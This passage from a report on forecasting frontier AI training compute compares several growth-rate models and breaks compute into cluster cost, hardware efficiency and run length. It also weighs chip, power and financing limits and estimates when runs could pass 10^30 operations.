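| Constant rate, widened | 1.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 to 1 × 10^31 | 1.5 × 10^37 | 3 × 10^35 to 8 × 10^38 |

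For 2030, the highest median is only about three times the lowest, and all four ranges overlap. They differ mainly at the lower end, where an early slowdown could leave compute at about a tenth of the other ranges' lower bounds. For 2040, the highest median is about 45,000 times the lowest.

The drifting-rate median is slightly lower than the constant-rate median because the Kalman filter estimates today's growth at 4.7-fold a year instead of fivefold.

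A mean-reverting rate needs a long-run average, and the record has no obvious one. If the average is fivefold growth, the median stays close to the first row. But before 2012, training compute doubled only about every two years. If growth returned towards that rate, closing a tenth of the gap each year, the median for 2040 would be about 1 × 10^33.

The 2040 results are also sensitive to the other judgements. Raising the step size from 0.06 to 0.10 increases the drifting-rate model's 90% factor from 160 to 1,400. Lowering the yearly chance of a slowdown from 25% to 10% raises the regime-switching model's median from 3 × 10^32 to 2 × 10^34.

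A rough cost calculation shows that three of the four projections for 2040 are not believable. Suppose Grok 4's training run used $0.5 billion worth of hardware, and performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. A run at the constant-rate median for 2040 would then cost about $39,000 trillion, more than 300 times the world's current yearly output. If the economy grows by 3% a year, spending 1% of world output in 2040 on a single run would buy only about 7 × 10^32 operations. The 90% ranges for the constant, drifting and widened projections lie entirely above that limit. The regime-switching projection has a median below the limit, but the top of its 90% range is more than a thousand times higher than the limit.

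Performance per dollar would have to improve 2.9-fold every year for compute to reach the constant-rate median at a cost of 1% of world output. An economic boom caused by AI could make larger budgets possible, but assuming such a boom goes beyond extending the trend.

### Splitting compute into its parts

Forecasting the parts separately makes it possible to check each one against what developers can buy and build. A simple split is:

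training compute = cost of the computer cluster × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

Improving performance per dollar accounts for 0.40 of compute's growth rate of 1.61, and longer runs account for 0.34. The remaining 0.87 comes from more expensive clusters, and it means that cluster cost grows 2.4-fold each year.

The cost of a training run, unlike the cost of the cluster, already depends on the run's length, because a run that lasts twice as long uses up about twice as much of the cluster's value. Multiplying 3.5-fold growth in the cost of a run by the growth in both performance per dollar and run length would therefore count the longer runs twice, and would give compute growth of 7.3-fold a year instead of fivefold.

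Run length is the part of compute growth most likely to stop soon. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a shorter run may overtake a very long one that began before it. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the trend will reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. If run length stopped growing in mid-2027 and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. The constant-rate median forecast would fall by a factor of 2.7 for 2030 and about 80 for 2040. Developers could avoid some of this slowdown by buying more chips.

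### How correlation changes the range

As with the cost of a whole energy system, the range for the total depends on how the parts are correlated. For two parts, *A* and *B*, with correlation *r*:

variance of total = variance of *A* + variance of *B* + 2*r* × (standard deviation of *A*) × (standard deviation of *B*)

With three parts, each pair of parts adds a similar term. Suppose the standard deviation of average yearly growth until 2030 is 0.20 for cluster cost, 0.10 for performance per dollar and 0.10 for run length. These values are judgements that leave room for changes after the forecast date.

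| Correlation between the parts | Standard deviation of total growth rate | 90% factor after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 for every pair | 0.33 | 15 |
| Perfect for every pair | 0.40 | 27 |
| −0.5 between cluster cost and run length only | 0.20 | 5.2 |

The correlation between spending and compute per dollar could be positive or negative. High spending may speed up hardware progress over several years, but strong demand can push up prices in the short run. Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026. Cluster size and run length may partly offset each other, since a developer who cannot get enough chips can train for longer.

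Epoch AI separately estimated the growth in chip speed, number of chips and training time since 2018. There is a little evidence that the errors in these estimates are close to independent, or slightly offsetting. If they were independent, the top of the 80% range for total growth would be 1.40 times the bottom. The actual ratio was 1.38 for models with data on all three parts. It was only 1.24 for all models with a compute estimate, but that is a different set of models. We can learn little from this about future shocks, such as a financial crisis that delays chip orders and new factories together.

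### What could limit growth

The constant-rate median for 2030 is a run of 1.6 × 10^30 operations. Completing it in nine months would require about 94 million H100-equivalents, if each delivers about 7 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed.

**Chip supply.** If AI chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock would reach about 870 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The median run would then need 11% of all the AI chips ever sold, and a run at the top of the constant-rate range would need about 40%. In 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. More processor factories alone would not have removed that limit.

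**Electricity.** The ratio of the record for computing power at one site to the record for electrical power has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, which suggests that chips are becoming more efficient at that rate. If this continues, the median run would need around 40 gigawatts, about twice the power needed for all the AI chips sold by late 2025, including cooling and other equipment.

**Finance.** Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so 40 gigawatts would cost about $1.5 trillion. The chip supply above would also require total AI investment to grow from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to about $5 trillion, or roughly 4% of world output, in 2029. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by five of the largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, so further growth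 increasingly depends on borrowing and outside investors.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open by late 2028 are already under construction or in planning. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest today, until late 2027. The largest site planned for early 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips. A nine-month training run there, starting in January 2028, would reach about 6 × 10^28 operations by October. The constant-rate forecast's median for that month is 9 × 10^28, so staying on trend would probably require linking several sites.

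None of these limits is fixed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, using Anthropic's expansion as its example. Revenue is also rising quickly, with OpenAI's growing from $13 billion to over $40 billion a year in the 12 months to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). But revenue growth makes the limits harder to model, because how much investors will provide depends on how useful the previous AI models were.

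### Putting a limit inside the simulation

Running a simulation without limits and then deleting every result that seems too high gives the wrong distribution. Suppose a single training run in 2030 can use at most 20% of the world's chips for nine months, which allows about 3 × 10^30 operations. About 20% of the constant-rate simulations exceed this. Deleting them lowers the median from 1.6 × 10^30 to 1.3 × 10^30, even though the limit has no effect on simulations near the median.

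Simulations in which a developer wants more chips than the world can supply should stay in the forecast, with compute set at or near the supply limit, because the developer would train on as many chips as it could get. Deleting them treats strong demand for compute as evidence that the whole simulation was impossible. Keeping them at the limit leaves the median unchanged and lowers only the upper tail.

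Moving the final results down to the limit would fix the median for one year but not the path. A simulation that hits a chip shortage in 2029 should have less compute in later years too, unless supply catches up. To capture this, the forecaster can apply the limits in each simulated year:

1. Draw that year's growth in desired spending and performance per dollar, with any correlation between them.
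2. Calculate the largest cluster that finance, chip supply, electricity and completed buildings would each allow.
3. Build the desired cluster or the smallest of those limits, whichever is lower.
4. Multiply by the length of the run, up to about nine months.
5. Update the limits for the next year, using that year's investment and revenue.

The limits should vary between simulations because nobody knows them precisely. One simulation might let a single training run use 5% of the world's chips, while another might allow 40%. The upper tail then thins out gradually instead of stopping at one value. The limits should also share some causes. For example, a recession would reduce borrowing and delay new power plants, so drawing the limits on funding and power independently would understate the chance that both are tight.

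If the forecaster sets limits this way, an assumed slowdown may be unnecessary. Growth will already slow in simulations where developers run out of chips or money, so adding the 25% yearly chance of a slowdown could count the same cause twice.

### When will compute cross a threshold?

The table shows when the largest training run would pass 10^30 operations, 2,000 times Grok 4's compute, under the four projections above that have no explicit limits.

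| Method | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Mid-2029 | Spring 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Drifting rate | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2031 |
| Switch to slower growth | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2031 | Spring 2040 |
| Constant rate, widened | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2031 |

These dates come from the chance that compute is above the threshold at each date. One unusually large run could cross it slightly earlier.

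The range for the date is skewed towards later years even when the range for compute is symmetric in logarithms, because the time needed is the distance to the threshold divided by the growth rate. Reaching 10^30 requires an increase of 7.6 in the logarithm. At growth rates of 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8, this takes 3.8, 4.8, 6.3 and 9.5 years, so each drop of 0.4 in the growth rate causes a longer delay than the one before.

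A possible slowdown skews the projected dates much further toward late ones. In the regime-switching projection, the early date is less than two years before the median, but the late date is almost nine years after it. If growth slows just before compute reaches the threshold, the remaining growth takes much longer. Compute doubles in five months if it grows fivefold a year, but takes more than a year to double if it grows 1.8-fold. A twofold error in the starting value therefore shifts the projected date more after a slowdown.

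In some simulations with limits, compute may never reach the threshold. The average crossing date is then undefined, and averaging only the simulations that do cross would make the forecast too early. A forecaster can instead report the chance of crossing by particular years, and the median date if at least half of the simulations cross. In the regime-switching projection, the chance of passing 10^30 is 34% by mid-2030, 51% by mid-2031 and 95% by mid-2040.
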